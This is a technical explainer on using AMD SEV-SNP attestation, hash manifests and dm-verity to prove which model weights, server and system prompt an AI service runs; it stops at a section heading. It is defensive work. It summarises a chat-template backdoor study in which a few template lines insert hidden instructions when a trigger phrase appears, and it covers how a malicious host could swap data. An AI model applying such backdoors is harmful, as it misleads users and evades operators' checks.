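# Committing to an AI model, server and prompt at launch with AMD SEV-SNP: HOST_DATA and the launch digest

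## What does an SEV-SNP attestation report prove about a running machine?

AMD SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) is a security feature of AMD's EPYC server processors. It prevents a computer's operator from reading the memory of a virtual machine running on that computer, though the operator can still start and stop the virtual machine. It also issues attestation reports, which are signed records of what the virtual machine contained when it started. The usual customer is a company that rents computers from a cloud provider and would rather not trust the provider with its data. Operators of AI services can also use the reports to give users evidence about the model behind the service.

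Without an attestation report, users of a chat service have little evidence of what produces the answers they see. The operator may state that the answers come from a particular set of weights (the numbers that training produced and that make up the model), run by a particular server program, with a particular system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) before every conversation. But a cheaper model or an edited prompt might give answers that look much the same. The operator also owns the hardware, and so can fake the result of any ordinary software check that runs on it. Useful evidence therefore has to come from a part of the machine that the operator does not control.

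### Hashes and commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SEV-SNP uses SHA-384 for its measurements, which produces a 48-byte hash; the related SHA-256 produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A hash can therefore identify a file, and anyone who has the file can check it by computing the hash again and comparing the two.

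This makes a hash useful as a commitment, a value that someone publishes or signs in advance and cannot later claim stands for different data. Suppose an operator publishes the hash of a system prompt in March and the prompt itself in June. A reader who hashes the June text and gets the March value knows that the operator had chosen exactly that text by March, but not whether any server ever used it. Attestation can fill this gap by tying a hash to a particular machine.

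### The host as adversary

The hypervisor is the program that divides a physical computer's memory and processor time among several virtual machines. On an ordinary server, it can read and rewrite all of their memory, so whoever controls it can copy their data or alter their programs as they run. A confidential VM, or guest, is a virtual machine whose memory the hardware protects from the hypervisor. The chip encrypts that memory with a key the hypervisor never holds. If the hypervisor swaps one page of memory for another, replays an old page or moves a page to a different address, the hardware raises a fault that the guest can catch.

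A second, much smaller processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, manages those keys. *AMD SEV-SNP*, a technical primer (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), describes it as an ARM Cortex-A5 microcontroller that starts before the main cores and runs its own firmware. Even the most privileged software on the main cores cannot read its internal state. The AMD Secure Processor launches guests, measures what the host loads into them, and signs the reports. "Host" here means the machine's operator and the operator's software, including the hypervisor.

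The threat model, which lists what an attacker may do and what the defender takes for granted, treats the host as potentially hostile. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022), a set of slides from AMD, assumes that the cloud provider may run a malicious hypervisor, attach malicious devices, misconfigure the platform, or launch the guest from an altered image. An altered image will often still start, but SEV-SNP will produce a different measurement, so a verifier (whoever checks the report before trusting the guest) can refuse to hand over secrets. In Powell's words, attestation "delays and delegates the security decision". The provider can still decline to run the guest, and SEV-SNP does not guarantee availability.

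A verifier still has to trust several parties and things:

- AMD, for the silicon, the firmware of the AMD Secure Processor and the custody of the signing keys;
- the cryptographic algorithms;
- whoever has physical possession of the machine, to refrain from tampering with the hardware;
- the code inside the guest, which the hardware shields from the host but not from its own bugs.

SEV-SNP's threat model also excludes side channels, which are leaks through timing, shared caches and the like. When researchers reported that a malicious hypervisor could spy on guests through the processor's controls for sharing cache and memory bandwidth, AMD replied in *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* that such techniques were out of scope. For an AI service, these leaks matter more for the privacy of users' conversations than for verifying which model is running.

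SEV-SNP's threat model suits a cloud customer who builds the guest, runs it on a provider's hardware and reads the report. An AI company that owns its servers is both customer and provider, and its users are the ones relying on the report. Two of the threat model's assumptions then matter more. Users must trust guest code that the company wrote, so they, or someone they trust, have to inspect it. They must also trust the company not to attack the hardware physically, even though they want to check that same company's claims. Renting the hardware from a separate cloud company reduces the second problem, provided that the two companies do not collude.

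### Three fields of the report

An attestation report is a binary record of about one kilobyte. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines its layout. Three of the report's fields matter most for committing to a model.

| Field | Size | Who fills it | When | Can it change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEASUREMENT | 48 bytes | The AMD Secure Processor, from what the host loads | During launch | No |
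| HOST_DATA | 32 bytes | The host | Once, at the end of launch | No |
| REPORT_DATA | 64 bytes | The guest | With each request for a report | Yes, in every report |

MEASUREMENT holds the launch digest, a SHA-384 value that summarises the guest's initial memory. The host chooses what to load, but the AMD Secure Processor computes the digest, so the host cannot load one image and report another.

HOST_DATA is a field that the host fills at launch. The specification calls it "opaque host-supplied data" and says the firmware does not interpret it. The AMD Secure Processor copies the value into every later report for that guest. A verifier who sees a hash there learns that the host supplied it at launch and has not replaced it since. The hash's presence does not prove that the guest uses it, since that depends on the guest's code.

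A guest can request any number of reports, at any time, and each request includes 64 bytes of the guest's choice, which the firmware copies into REPORT_DATA. The request passes through the hypervisor, but the guest first encrypts it with a key that only the guest and the AMD Secure Processor hold, so the hypervisor can block the request but cannot alter it. Newer firmware also lets the host request a report about a guest. In that case the firmware fills REPORT_DATA with zeros and marks the report as host-requested, so the operator cannot use it to present its own data as the guest's.

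Guests use those 64 bytes to tie a report to something outside it. A verifier can send a random number and check that it appears in the report, which rules out replay of an old report. Or the guest can generate a key pair for its encrypted web connections and include the hash of the public key in the report. A verifier who finds the same key on the connection then knows that the connection ends inside that guest, not at another machine the operator has placed in front of it. Users of an AI service need this second use, because a valid report about one machine doesn't help them if another machine answers their questions.

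The rest of the report describes the platform and the terms of the launch: firmware versions, a chip identifier, and a policy that records, for example, whether the host may use debugging commands on the guest. AMD's January 2025 specification covers version 3 of the report, while Asad and colleagues describe version 5, which also lists the vulnerability mitigations in force. Both versions include the three fields in the table.

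If the signature and the field values check out, the verifier has good evidence that a genuine AMD chip, with firmware of a stated version, launched a guest from particular bytes, and that this guest supplied the REPORT_DATA. If REPORT_DATA contains a random number the verifier just sent, the report also shows that the guest is running now. The MEASUREMENT still covers only the guest's state at launch, even if the guest has been running for thirty days and the report was signed today.

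### Registers that record later events

Other designs deal with this by means of a runtime measurement register. It is a small piece of protected storage that software can change in only one way, by extending it:

R := H(R ‖ x)

R is the register's current value, x is a new measurement (typically the hash of a file the machine is about to use), ‖ joins the two end to end, and H is the hash function. The result replaces the old value.

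If a guest extends its register first with the hash w of the model weights and then with the hash p of the system prompt, the register goes from a known starting value R₀ to H(H(R₀ ‖ w) ‖ p). Extending with p before w gives a different result. No later extension can return the register to a value without w in its history, because that would require finding an input that hashes to a value chosen beforehand, which nobody can do. The guest also keeps a list of what it added. A verifier repeats the calculation from this list and compares the result with the register's value in the signed report. If someone has removed an entry from the list, the two values will not match.

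This append-only property matters when a machine's software is compromised or changed after it has started. If each program measures the next one before running it, a malicious program's hash enters the register before the program runs, and the program cannot remove it. Similarly, if an operator changes the system prompt on Tuesday and restores the old one on Wednesday, and the server records every change, the register's value on Thursday reflects both changes. But the register holds only what software submits to it, so the code that does the recording must be trustworthy, because a server that loads a new prompt without recording it leaves no trace.

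Intel's rival technology, TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), has registers of this kind. A patch on the Linux kernel mailing list (2025) lists one build-time register, MRTD, and four runtime registers, RTMRs, which a guest extends through a dedicated call to the TDX module. According to the Linux kernel documentation (2025), reading an RTMR returns its current value, and writing 48 bytes to it extends it. TDX also has three fixed 48-byte fields for identifying a guest's owner and configuration. These are rough counterparts of HOST_DATA, so a TDX guest can combine a commitment at launch with a record of what followed. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*, the first three runtime registers on its cloud cover the firmware's configuration, the boot loader, and the kernel with its command line. The fourth is free for the user's own measurements, so an AI server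 could record a measurement of its weights there.

SEV-SNP hardware has no equivalent runtime measurement registers. Google Cloud describes "a single launch MEASUREMENT register" for AMD guests. Ortiz's *tsm*, a proposal for a common Linux interface to runtime registers, lists Intel TDX, Arm CCA and RISC-V CoVE as architectures that have them, but not AMD. *Intel TDX*, a page from the confidential-computing company Edgeless Systems, states that AMD SEV lacks hardware-backed runtime registers, so reflecting a guest's later state takes more work in software. AMD's own table of SEV features by processor generation, which runs up to the EPYC 9006, doesn't list one either. The table may be incomplete, but the firmware specification also gives the guest no message for extending a measurement. A virtual TPM, a security module implemented in software, can imitate the missing registers. Google provides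 one on its AMD guests and describes its measurements as software-attested, in contrast to those from the AMD Secure Processor.

### Identity, fixed at launch

Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior". If an image contains a hidden backdoor, the AMD Secure Processor will still measure it correctly, and the report will be valid. The verifier has to know from another source which measurements belong to trustworthy software. Similarly, a hash can identify a file of model weights, but it doesn't show whether the model is truthful, safe or any good. The launch digest also doesn't change if an attacker breaks into the server program after launch.

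In one common way of starting a guest, the launch digest covers the virtual firmware, the Linux kernel, the initial ramdisk (a small file system for the first stage of booting), the kernel's command line and the initial state of the processor. It doesn't cover disks that the guest mounts later or anything the guest downloads. On Google's cloud, the digest covers only the virtual firmware, the processor state and the layout of a few special pages. Model weights are large files that a server normally reads from disk or fetches over a network after booting, so two guests with identical launch digests can serve different models.

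An operator who wants a report to count as evidence about the weights, the server and the prompt must thus choose them before the guest starts. The operator can include them, or a hash of them, in what the host loads at launch, or put the hash in HOST_DATA. For large files such as the weights, a program inside the measured image must then enforce the choice. It reads the weights from disk, hashes them, and starts the server only if the result matches the committed value. The report shows that the guest started with this program, so the verifier can infer which weights were loaded without observing the loading itself.

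That reasoning applies only to what the program checks. If the program also compares the system prompt with a committed hash and accepts no changes afterwards, the operator must launch a new guest to use a new prompt, and that guest's reports will carry a different value. If the program takes the prompt from an unchecked file or a later message, the reports will be the same for every prompt.

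## How can one short hash stand for model weights, server code and a system prompt?

The report's launch-time fields have only 48 bytes for the launch digest and 32 for HOST_DATA, but an operator may need to commit to 140 GB of weights, a server program and a prompt. The operator can hash each component separately, list the hashes in a short document called a manifest, and then hash the manifest. Changing any component changes its entry in the manifest, and therefore the manifest's hash.

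The manifest has to identify the weights because the launch image often doesn't. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper on running AI models inside protected hardware, calls for a generic loader that can serve many models. It also assumes that an attacker controls the storage holding the weights, so software inside the guest has to check the weights it receives.

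### An example manifest

Suppose a company runs a chat service on a model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the weights take up 140 GB. The company writes the following manifest in JSON, a common text format for structured data ("…" stands for omitted digits):

```json
{
  "chat_template": "sha256:4be1…07",
  "launch": {
    "adapters": [],
    "context_length": 131072,
    "quantisation": "none"
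  },
  "server_image": "sha256:b7d0…e8",
  "system_prompt": "sha256:c35a…91",
  "tokenizer": "sha256:08fe…3d",
  "version": 7,
  "weights_root": "sha256:9f2c…41"
}
```

Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models inside confidential VMs, gives a similar sample configuration in *Model weights*. It contains a hash for the weights, a hash for the server's container image (the packaged program and its files) and the command that starts the server.

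One of the launch settings is quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. This reduces the memory the model needs and can change its answers. Another is the adapter, a small set of extra weights that alters the model's behaviour without changing the original weights.

| Entry | What it identifies | What could change unnoticed without it |
|---|---|---|
| weights_root | The disk volume holding the weights | The operator could serve a smaller, older or quantised model |
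| server_image | The program that runs the model | A modified server could skip layers, reuse cached answers or forward requests to another model |
| launch | The settings the server starts with | The server could cut off long conversations, quantise the weights on loading or add an adapter |
| tokenizer | The rules for splitting text into the units the model reads | The model could receive different units for the same text |
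| chat_template | The program that joins the prompt and messages into one text | The template could insert hidden instructions |
| system_prompt | The operator's standing instructions | The operator could edit the instructions |
| version | The release number | The operator could go back to an old release with a known fault |

Many of these changes would save the operator money. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) lists smaller models, quantised weights, shortened context, cheaper system prompts and cached answers among the substitutions a provider could make, and notes that they can't be detected from the visible text if they are rare enough. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) asked commercial services for random numbers and strings and compared statistical patterns in the replies. They could tell apart 14 of 15 pairs of providers offering nominally the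 same model, and they attribute the differences to quantisation and low-level arithmetic routines. In the example, the weights_root and launch entries would cover the quantisation, and server_image would cover the routines.

The launch settings need an entry because some servers can quantise weights as they load them. The disk may then hold exactly the committed 16-bit weights while the graphics processor (GPU) runs a 4-bit version.

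The chat template is a program that runs on every request, though it is easy to overlook because it looks like formatting. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to the templates of open-weight models. When a user's message contained a trigger phrase, the altered template inserted hidden instructions ahead of the system prompt. The attack worked across eighteen models, and factual accuracy on triggered questions fell from 90% to 15% on average. The researchers measured no loss without the trigger. The weights never changed, so a hash of the weights alone would still have matched. The attacker in the paper redistributes a model file, but an operator could make the same edit.

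Model publishers often ship the tokenizer and template in the same folder as the weights. If weights_root covers the whole folder, the separate entries for those two files are redundant unless the server loads either one from somewhere else, such as a path in its launch command.

The version number matters to a verifier who accepts any manifest the company has signed. The signature on last year's manifest is still valid, so without a number (or a date) the verifier can't tell that the company has withdrawn it. A verifier who keeps a list of acceptable manifest hashes can delete the old one instead.

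Song's own commitment, for a system that relies on cryptographic proofs instead of trusted hardware, also includes the rule for choosing each next token from the model's probabilities and the conditions for stopping. In the example, the server's code determines these. If the server also reads them from a settings file, that file needs an entry too.

### Merkle trees and dm-verity

The company could compute weights_root by running all 140 GB through SHA-256 once, but checking any piece of the data would then require reading all of it. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the data in small blocks, then hashing groups of those hashes, and so on until only one hash, the root, is left. Checking a block then requires only that block and the groups of hashes on its path to the root.

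dm-verity is a Linux kernel feature that builds this idea into disk reads. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page describes the format. For the example, the company would prepare the tree as follows:

1. It packs the model's files into a read-only disk image and divides the image into blocks of 4,096 bytes (4 KiB). That gives 140,000,000,000 / 4,096, or about 34.2 million blocks.
2. It hashes each block with SHA-256, which gives 32 bytes per block. The input also includes a salt, a fixed value that the format puts in front of the data.
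3. It packs the hashes into new 4,096-byte blocks, each of which has room for 4,096 / 32 = 128 of them, and hashes these blocks in the same way.
4. It repeats step 3 until only one block remains. The hash of that block is the root hash.

| Level | Number of blocks | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 34,179,688 | 140 GB |
| Hashes, level 1 | 267,029 | 1.09 GB |
| Hashes, level 2 | 2,087 | 8.5 MB |
| Hashes, level 3 | 17 | 70 KB |
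| Hashes, level 4 | 1 | 4 KB |

The four levels of hashes add about 1.1 GB, or 0.8% of the original data, which agrees with what Tinfoil (2026) measured on its own models. A tree that joined hashes in pairs would need 26 levels for the same data.

The hash tree can be stored on the same untrusted disk as the weights. Only the 32-byte root hash has to reach the kernel from a source the host can't alter.

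When the server reads part of a weight file, the kernel fetches the block from disk, hashes it and compares the result with the block's entry at level 1. The level 1 block also came from the host's disk, so the kernel hashes it and compares the result with an entry at level 2, continuing up to the single block at level 4, whose hash must equal the root. This takes at most five hash computations. Neighbouring data blocks share hash blocks, which the kernel can keep in memory once it has checked them, so a long read needs little more than one hash computation per data block. If any comparison fails, the server receives an input/output error instead of the data.

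If the host changes a single weight, the hash of the data block containing it no longer matches its entry at level 1. The host controls the disk and can correct that entry, but this changes the hash of the level 1 block, so the host must then correct level 2, and so on. At the top, it would have to change the root hash, which is in the guest's protected memory.

The root hash identifies one particular disk image, so the same files packed in a different order or by a different version of the tool give a different root. A verifier can therefore recompute the root from public weights only if the layout is fixed. Tinfoil fixes the layout with numbered specifications, so anyone who downloads the same revision of a public model can rebuild the image and compare roots.

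A dm-verity disk usually also has a header containing the salt, the block sizes and the amount of data, and the host can edit this header too. The kernel code doesn't read it, but the tool that sets up the disk may. Tinfoil's packing software, *Modelwrap* (2026), ignores the header and takes these values from constants in its code or from the attested configuration.

### Checking once or at every read

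The previous section described a program that reads the weights from disk, hashes them, and starts the server if the result matches. The host can defeat this check if the server then reads the files from disk again, because the host answers every disk read the guest makes. It can return the genuine weights when the program hashes them and different weights when the server loads them. A guest with 64 GB of memory can't keep 140 GB of weights from the first read, so the server has to request them from the host again. SEV-SNP's memory protection doesn't help, because the false data arrives through an ordinary disk read.

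Signed model files leave the same gap. In the signing format that OpenSSF (the Open Source Security Foundation) describes, a list gives every file with its hash, and the signature covers the list. A valid signature is good evidence that the files were genuine when someone checked them, but a malicious hypervisor can alter the disk afterward. Tinfoil chose dm-verity over signature checking for this reason.

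A single check is enough if the guest hashes the same copy it later uses. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes hashing the weights once at startup and reusing the result for all later answers. This is sound as long as the hashed copy stays in protected memory and the model runs from it, which takes a lot of memory for large models. Alternatively, the server can hash each piece of the file as it sends it to the GPU, and answer questions only after the final hash matches. But this requires modifying the server, which then has to process data from an untrusted disk before verifying it.

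With dm-verity, the server needs no changes because the kernel does the checking. Loading takes longer, but once the weights are in GPU memory, answering questions needs no more disk checks. The system prompt is a few kilobytes at most, so the simpler method works well for it. A program reads the prompt into memory, hashes that copy and passes the same copy to the server.

Some of dm-verity's options weaken the guarantee without changing the root hash. With check_at_most_once, the kernel checks each data block only on its first read, which misses tampering while the system is running, according to the Linux kernel documentation. With ignore_corruption, the kernel logs a bad block but still returns it to the server. A verifier therefore needs evidence of the options as well as the root hash.

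### Fixing the manifest's bytes

The last step is to hash the manifest itself, and here the exact bytes matter. These two lines mean the same thing to any program that reads JSON:

```json
{"version":7,"launch":{"context_length":131072}}
{ "launch": {"context_length": 1.31072e5}, "version": 7 }
```

If the company's software writes the manifest one way and the verifier's software rebuilds it another way, the two hashes will differ and the check will fail, even though nobody has changed the weights, code or prompt.

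One remedy is a canonical encoding, a set of rules that gives each document exactly one form. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman define one for JSON in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*. Their rules remove the spaces between elements, sort the keys, write every number in a fixed way and encode the result as UTF-8 (the standard way of turning text into bytes). The keys of the example manifest are already sorted, so the rules would remove only its spaces and line breaks.

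The rules also forbid duplicate keys. If a manifest had two system_prompt entries, some JSON parsers would keep the first and others the last. A verifier might then approve one prompt while the guest enforced the other, even though both had computed the same manifest hash.

JCS does not change the characters in a string, so two system prompts that look identical can have different hashes. For example, Unicode allows "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. A line break that a text editor adds to the end of the prompt also changes the hash. The company must therefore publish or archive the prompt as an exact file, since a copy pasted from a web page may not match.

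The company can distribute the manifest as a file that nobody reformats, instead of using a canonical encoding. The guest and the verifier hash the file exactly as they receive it, before reading its contents.

The hashed data should show where each component ends and the next begins. If it were just the chat template followed by the system prompt, the company could move a sentence from the end of the template to the start of the prompt without changing the hash. Storing each item's length in front of it prevents this, and Song's system encodes users' requests that way. In the example manifest, the JSON structure separates the entries.

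The canonical manifest is a few hundred bytes long, and SHA-256 reduces it to 32 bytes. A verifier can't recover the entries from the hash, so the company also has to supply the manifest. The verifier hashes the manifest and compares the result with the attested value. If they match, the entries are the ones the company committed to.

### Hashing a secret prompt

Companies often want to keep their system prompts secret while publishing the rest of the manifest, but a plain hash doesn't always hide a short text. Suppose an outsider has seen a company's prompt for one customer and guesses that the others differ only in the customer's name and the language. With 1,000 possible names and 50 languages, there are 50,000 candidates, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in well under a second. If one of the hashes matches the one in the manifest, the outsider has the whole prompt. A rival with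 a leaked draft could also hash it to confirm that it is genuine. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* asserts that hashes of private values reveal nothing about them, which is wrong for text that someone can guess.

The usual defence is to add a random salt:

h = SHA-256(s ‖ p)

Here p is the prompt and s is the salt, a random value of fixed length. The company publishes h and keeps both s and p secret, so the outsider would have to guess the salt as well as the prompt. The RFC Editor's *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, a specification for revealing chosen parts of a signed document, recommends at least 128 random bits, which gives at least 2¹²⁸ possible salts for every candidate prompt. This salt must stay secret, unlike the one in dm-verity, which is public and isn't used to hide data.

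The salted hash still works as a commitment. The company can later give s and p to an auditor, who recomputes h. The company can't find a different pair that gives the same h. The guest also needs s and p, which the company can send over an encrypted connection after launch.

A new salt changes the hash even if the prompt stays the same, so users who compare manifests would think the prompt had changed. The company can avoid this by keeping the same salt until it edits the prompt. It should then choose a new salt, because an auditor who learned the old one could otherwise test guesses at the new text.

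### Refusing what does not match

A guest can launch with the manifest's hash in HOST_DATA and never check it. A hash in the manifest constrains what the guest loads only if code covered by the launch digest (measured code) rejects anything that doesn't match.

In the example, a small startup program in the launch image could do most of the checking. It hashes the manifest and stops if the result differs from the committed value. It then passes weights_root to dm-verity in the measured kernel, which rejects any block that doesn't match. It checks the hash of the server's container image before running it, takes the launch settings only from the manifest, and checks the hashes of the tokenizer, template and prompt in memory before passing them to the server. Because the startup program checks the server, which is outside the launch image, a verifier who has inspected both programs can rely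 on the server to enforce further rules, such as accepting no new system prompt while it runs. The startup program can't determine whether version 7 is still current, so the verifier has to reject an outdated release.

The measured code can also report what it found and leave the verifier to reject a mismatch. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an open-source server that hashes the secret weights it has loaded and puts the hash in the attestation evidence, for instance in REPORT_DATA. The verifier compares this hash with the expected one. A server with different code could report the same hash and run another model, so the verifier can trust the hash only because the server's code is open to inspection and the launch measurement and a log of later measurements show that this code is running.

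## How does the launch digest come to cover a manifest?

The startup program in the example compares the manifest's hash with a committed value, which must reach the guest without the host being able to alter it secretly. One option is to put the value in the data that the AMD Secure Processor measures at launch. The launch digest then depends on the manifest, and a verifier who knows the right digest will notice if the manifest has changed.

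### The three launch commands

AMD's firmware specification divides a launch into three commands, which the hypervisor sends to the AMD Secure Processor:

1. SNP_LAUNCH_START begins the launch. The hypervisor supplies the guest policy, and the AMD Secure Processor sets the launch digest to zero and generates the keys that the guest will later use to communicate with it.
2. SNP_LAUNCH_UPDATE adds a page (a fixed-size piece of memory) to the guest. The AMD Secure Processor updates the digest and encrypts the page. The hypervisor repeats this command until it has loaded everything the guest needs in order to start.
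3. SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH fixes the digest and allows the guest to run. The hypervisor supplies HOST_DATA with this command, and can also supply an ID block, a signed statement of the expected digest.

The AMD Secure Processor accepts SNP_LAUNCH_UPDATE only between SNP_LAUNCH_START and SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH, so the launch digest works much like a runtime measurement register that stops accepting entries when the guest starts.

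The guest policy isn't part of the digest. Two guests can have the same digest even if one policy lets the host use debugging commands and the other forbids them, so a verifier has to check the policy field of the report as well.

### How each page changes the digest

For each page of 4,096 bytes, the AMD Secure Processor fills in a 112-byte structure called PAGE_INFO:

| Offset | Size in bytes | Field | Value |
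|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | DIGEST_CUR | The digest so far |
| 48 | 48 | CONTENTS | The SHA-384 hash of the page, or zeros for some page types |
| 96 | 2 | LENGTH | The length of the structure |
| 98 | 1 | PAGE_TYPE | The type of page |
| 99 | 1 | IMI_PAGE | Whether the page belongs to an image that helps move the guest to another machine |
| 100 | 4 | VMPL permissions | What software at each lower privilege level in the guest may do with the page |
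| 104 | 8 | GPA | The page's address in the guest's memory |

It then hashes the structure to get the new digest:

digest := SHA-384(PAGE_INFO)

Written out for the i-th page, this is

Dᵢ = SHA-384(Dᵢ₋₁ ‖ Cᵢ ‖ mᵢ), with D₀ = 0

Here Cᵢ is the CONTENTS field and mᵢ is the last 16 bytes of the structure, from LENGTH to GPA. As with a runtime measurement register, the final digest depends on every entry and on their order. Loading the same code at a different address also changes the digest. The hypervisor may load memory in pages of 2 MB, but the AMD Secure Processor measures each of these as a series of 4,096-byte pages, so the page size doesn't affect the digest.

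The CONTENTS field depends on the type of page:

| Page type | Who supplies the contents | CONTENTS field |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The host | Hash of the page |
| Initial CPU state (VMSA) | The host | Hash of the page, with two clock settings counted as zero |
| Zero | The AMD Secure Processor, which fills the page with zeros | Zeros |
| Unmeasured | The host | Zeros |
| Secrets | The AMD Secure Processor | Zeros |
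| CPUID | The host, subject to checks | Zeros |

The VMSA (VM Save Area) holds the starting values of a virtual processor's registers, including the address of the first instruction. If the digest did not cover the VMSA, the host could start the guest at some other point in the measured code.

The secrets page contains the guest's keys for communicating with the AMD Secure Processor. These keys are random and differ at every launch, so nobody could predict the digest if it included them. The CPUID page tells the guest which features its processor has. The AMD Secure Processor checks these values and rejects the page if any would make the guest insecure. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, says that guest owners can add their own checks.

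The digest includes the type and address of every page of all six types, but not the contents of an unmeasured page. If the operator put a manifest in an unmeasured page, the host could replace it with any other manifest without changing the digest. The manifest or its hash therefore has to be in a normal page, or in a file whose hash is in a normal page.

### Direct boot

On Linux hosts, operators often start guests with QEMU, an open-source program for running virtual machines. Before launch, QEMU loads the virtual firmware, usually a build of the open-source OVMF, into the guest's memory. In a direct boot, the host also gives QEMU a kernel, an initial ramdisk and a command line. OVMF fetches these from QEMU after the guest has started, so they are not part of the initial memory.

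This used to leave a gap, which Murik and Franke's *Securing Linux VM boot with AMD SEV measurement* described in 2021 for the original SEV, the predecessor of SEV-SNP. A host could start QEMU with the genuine firmware and a malicious kernel. The hardware would measure only the firmware, the guest's owner would see the expected value and approve the launch, and the firmware would then load the malicious kernel.

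The solution was to add a short table of hashes to the initial memory. QEMU computes the SHA-256 hashes of the kernel, ramdisk and command line and writes them to a space that OVMF reserves. The hardware measures the table along with the firmware. When OVMF later fetches each file, it hashes the file and compares the result with the table.

Murik and Franke go through three things a malicious host might try:

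- If the host uses a different kernel, ramdisk or command line and puts its true hash in the table, the measurement changes.
- If the host replaces OVMF with a version that skips the comparison, the measurement changes as well.
- If the host puts the expected hashes in the table and then sends different files, the measurement is correct but OVMF won't load them.

In the last case, according to a comment in QEMU's copy of the OVMF code, the firmware enters an endless loop to prevent the boot. OVMF checks the files as it loads them into the guest's protected memory, so the host can't pass the check with one copy and then supply another, as it could with a disk that the guest reads twice.

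*i386/sev*, a change to QEMU's source code, brought the method to SEV-SNP. The table takes up only 168 bytes, but SEV-SNP measures whole 4,096-byte pages, so QEMU fills the rest of the page with zeros and loads it as a normal page.

The host has to turn this feature on. Ubuntu's *Confidential Computing with AMD* gives a launch command with the option kernel-hashes=on, and notes that operators can disable it. When the option is off, QEMU loads a page of zeros instead of the table, according to a copy of its source code hosted by OpenBMC, an open-source firmware project. The digest then no longer depends on the kernel, the ramdisk or the command line, but it differs from the digest of any launch that includes the table. A verifier who expects the table will therefore reject the report.

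The firmware must not read settings from unmeasured storage. For the older SEV and SEV-ES, QEMU's *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)* tells operators to build firmware that doesn't use an NVRAM store (where firmware normally saves its settings), because the hardware doesn't measure that store. The same reasoning applies to SEV-SNP.

### Tracing a change in the manifest

Suppose the company puts the manifest's hash on the kernel command line, as Tinfoil does with the hash of its configuration:

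```
console=ttyS0 manifest_sha256=5e0c…d2
```

The startup program in the ramdisk reads manifest_sha256 (a name made up for this example) and compares it with the hash of the manifest it receives. The manifest can come from an untrusted disk.

Now the company changes "version": 7 to "version": 8 and leaves everything else alone. The change reaches the launch digest in five steps:

1. The manifest has a new SHA-256 hash.
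2. The company writes the new hash on the command line.
3. QEMU hashes the command line, including the zero byte that marks its end, and gets a new 32-byte value.
4. QEMU writes this value into the table of hashes. The other 4,064 bytes of the page stay the same, but the page's SHA-384 hash changes, and with it the CONTENTS field for that page.
5. The digest after that page is different. The AMD Secure Processor includes it in the PAGE_INFO structure for the next page, and so on until the last page. The final digest therefore changes too, even though the later pages are the same as before.

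The firmware, kernel and ramdisk have not changed, but the report now has a different MEASUREMENT. A verifier who expects version 7 will reject the report.

The host might try to deliver the new manifest while keeping the old digest. If it leaves the old hash on the command line, the startup program finds a mismatch and stops. If it sends OVMF a command line with the new hash but leaves the old entry in the table, OVMF stops. If it also updates the table, the digest changes.

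A verifier should know the whole command line, because other parameters can change the kernel's behavior. One of them sets which program Linux runs first, so a host could use it to bypass the startup program. Adding that parameter would change the digest, but a verifier would notice only if they knew which digest to expect without it.

### Where to put the manifest

The command line is one of several places for the manifest or its hash:

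| Place | What it can hold | How the digest covers it | What a new manifest requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel command line | The manifest's hash | Through the command line's hash in the table | A new command line |
| Initial ramdisk | The whole manifest | Through the ramdisk's hash in the table | A new ramdisk |
| Unified kernel image | The manifest or its hash | Through the kernel's hash in the table | A new image |
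| IGVM file | The manifest or its hash | Directly, if it is in a measured page | A new IGVM file |

The command line is the easiest to change, since the company can keep the same kernel and ramdisk for every release. After inspecting those two files once, a verifier needs to check only the new command line and manifest.

With the manifest in the ramdisk, the guest doesn't have to fetch it separately, and the startup program doesn't have to check it, because OVMF has already checked the whole ramdisk. But the company must rebuild the ramdisk for every new prompt, and verifiers must then confirm that nothing else in it has changed.

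A unified kernel image packs the kernel, the ramdisk and the command line into one file. In *AMD SEV-SNP Expected Launch Measurement Verification*, a hosting provider's guide, Aleksander builds a 77 MB image for Ubuntu, with about 63 million bytes for the ramdisk and 17 million for the kernel. The customer uploads the file, and QEMU passes it to the guest as the kernel, so one entry in the table covers everything in the file. This leaves fewer files to track, but changing one character of the manifest's hash requires a new 77 MB image.

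An IGVM (Independent Guest Virtual Machine) file describes the guest's entire initial state, including the virtual firmware and the starting values of the processors' registers. QEMU's *Independent Guest Virtual Machine (IGVM) support* explains that this lets whoever builds the file calculate the launch digest at the same time. The builder can put a manifest in a measured page, but the guest's software must know where to find it. The format also allows unmeasured pages, but the digest would not cover a manifest placed in one.

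The host can read whatever it loads at launch, so Murik and Franke recommend direct boot only for kernels and ramdisks that aren't secret. For the same reason, a manifest loaded this way should include a secret system prompt only as a salted hash.

The weights could in principle also go into the ramdisk or measured pages, but the launch would be slow. Each of the example's 34.2 million blocks would fill one page. If the host loaded them as normal pages, the AMD Secure Processor would compute two SHA-384 hashes for each page, one of the contents and one of the PAGE_INFO structure. According to Asad and colleagues, this small processor handles only security-critical operations. Even if it could process 100 MB a second, a rate assumed for illustration, the launch would take more than 23 minutes.

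If the weights were in a ramdisk, the guest's main processor would do most of the hashing, and much faster. But the guest would need enough ordinary memory to hold all 140 GB before Linux started, even if it only had to copy the weights to a GPU. The host could also read the weights, which rules out this method for a model that the company wants to keep secret from its cloud provider. If the manifest contains the dm-verity root hash instead, the digest commits to the weights through 32 bytes.

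### The ID block

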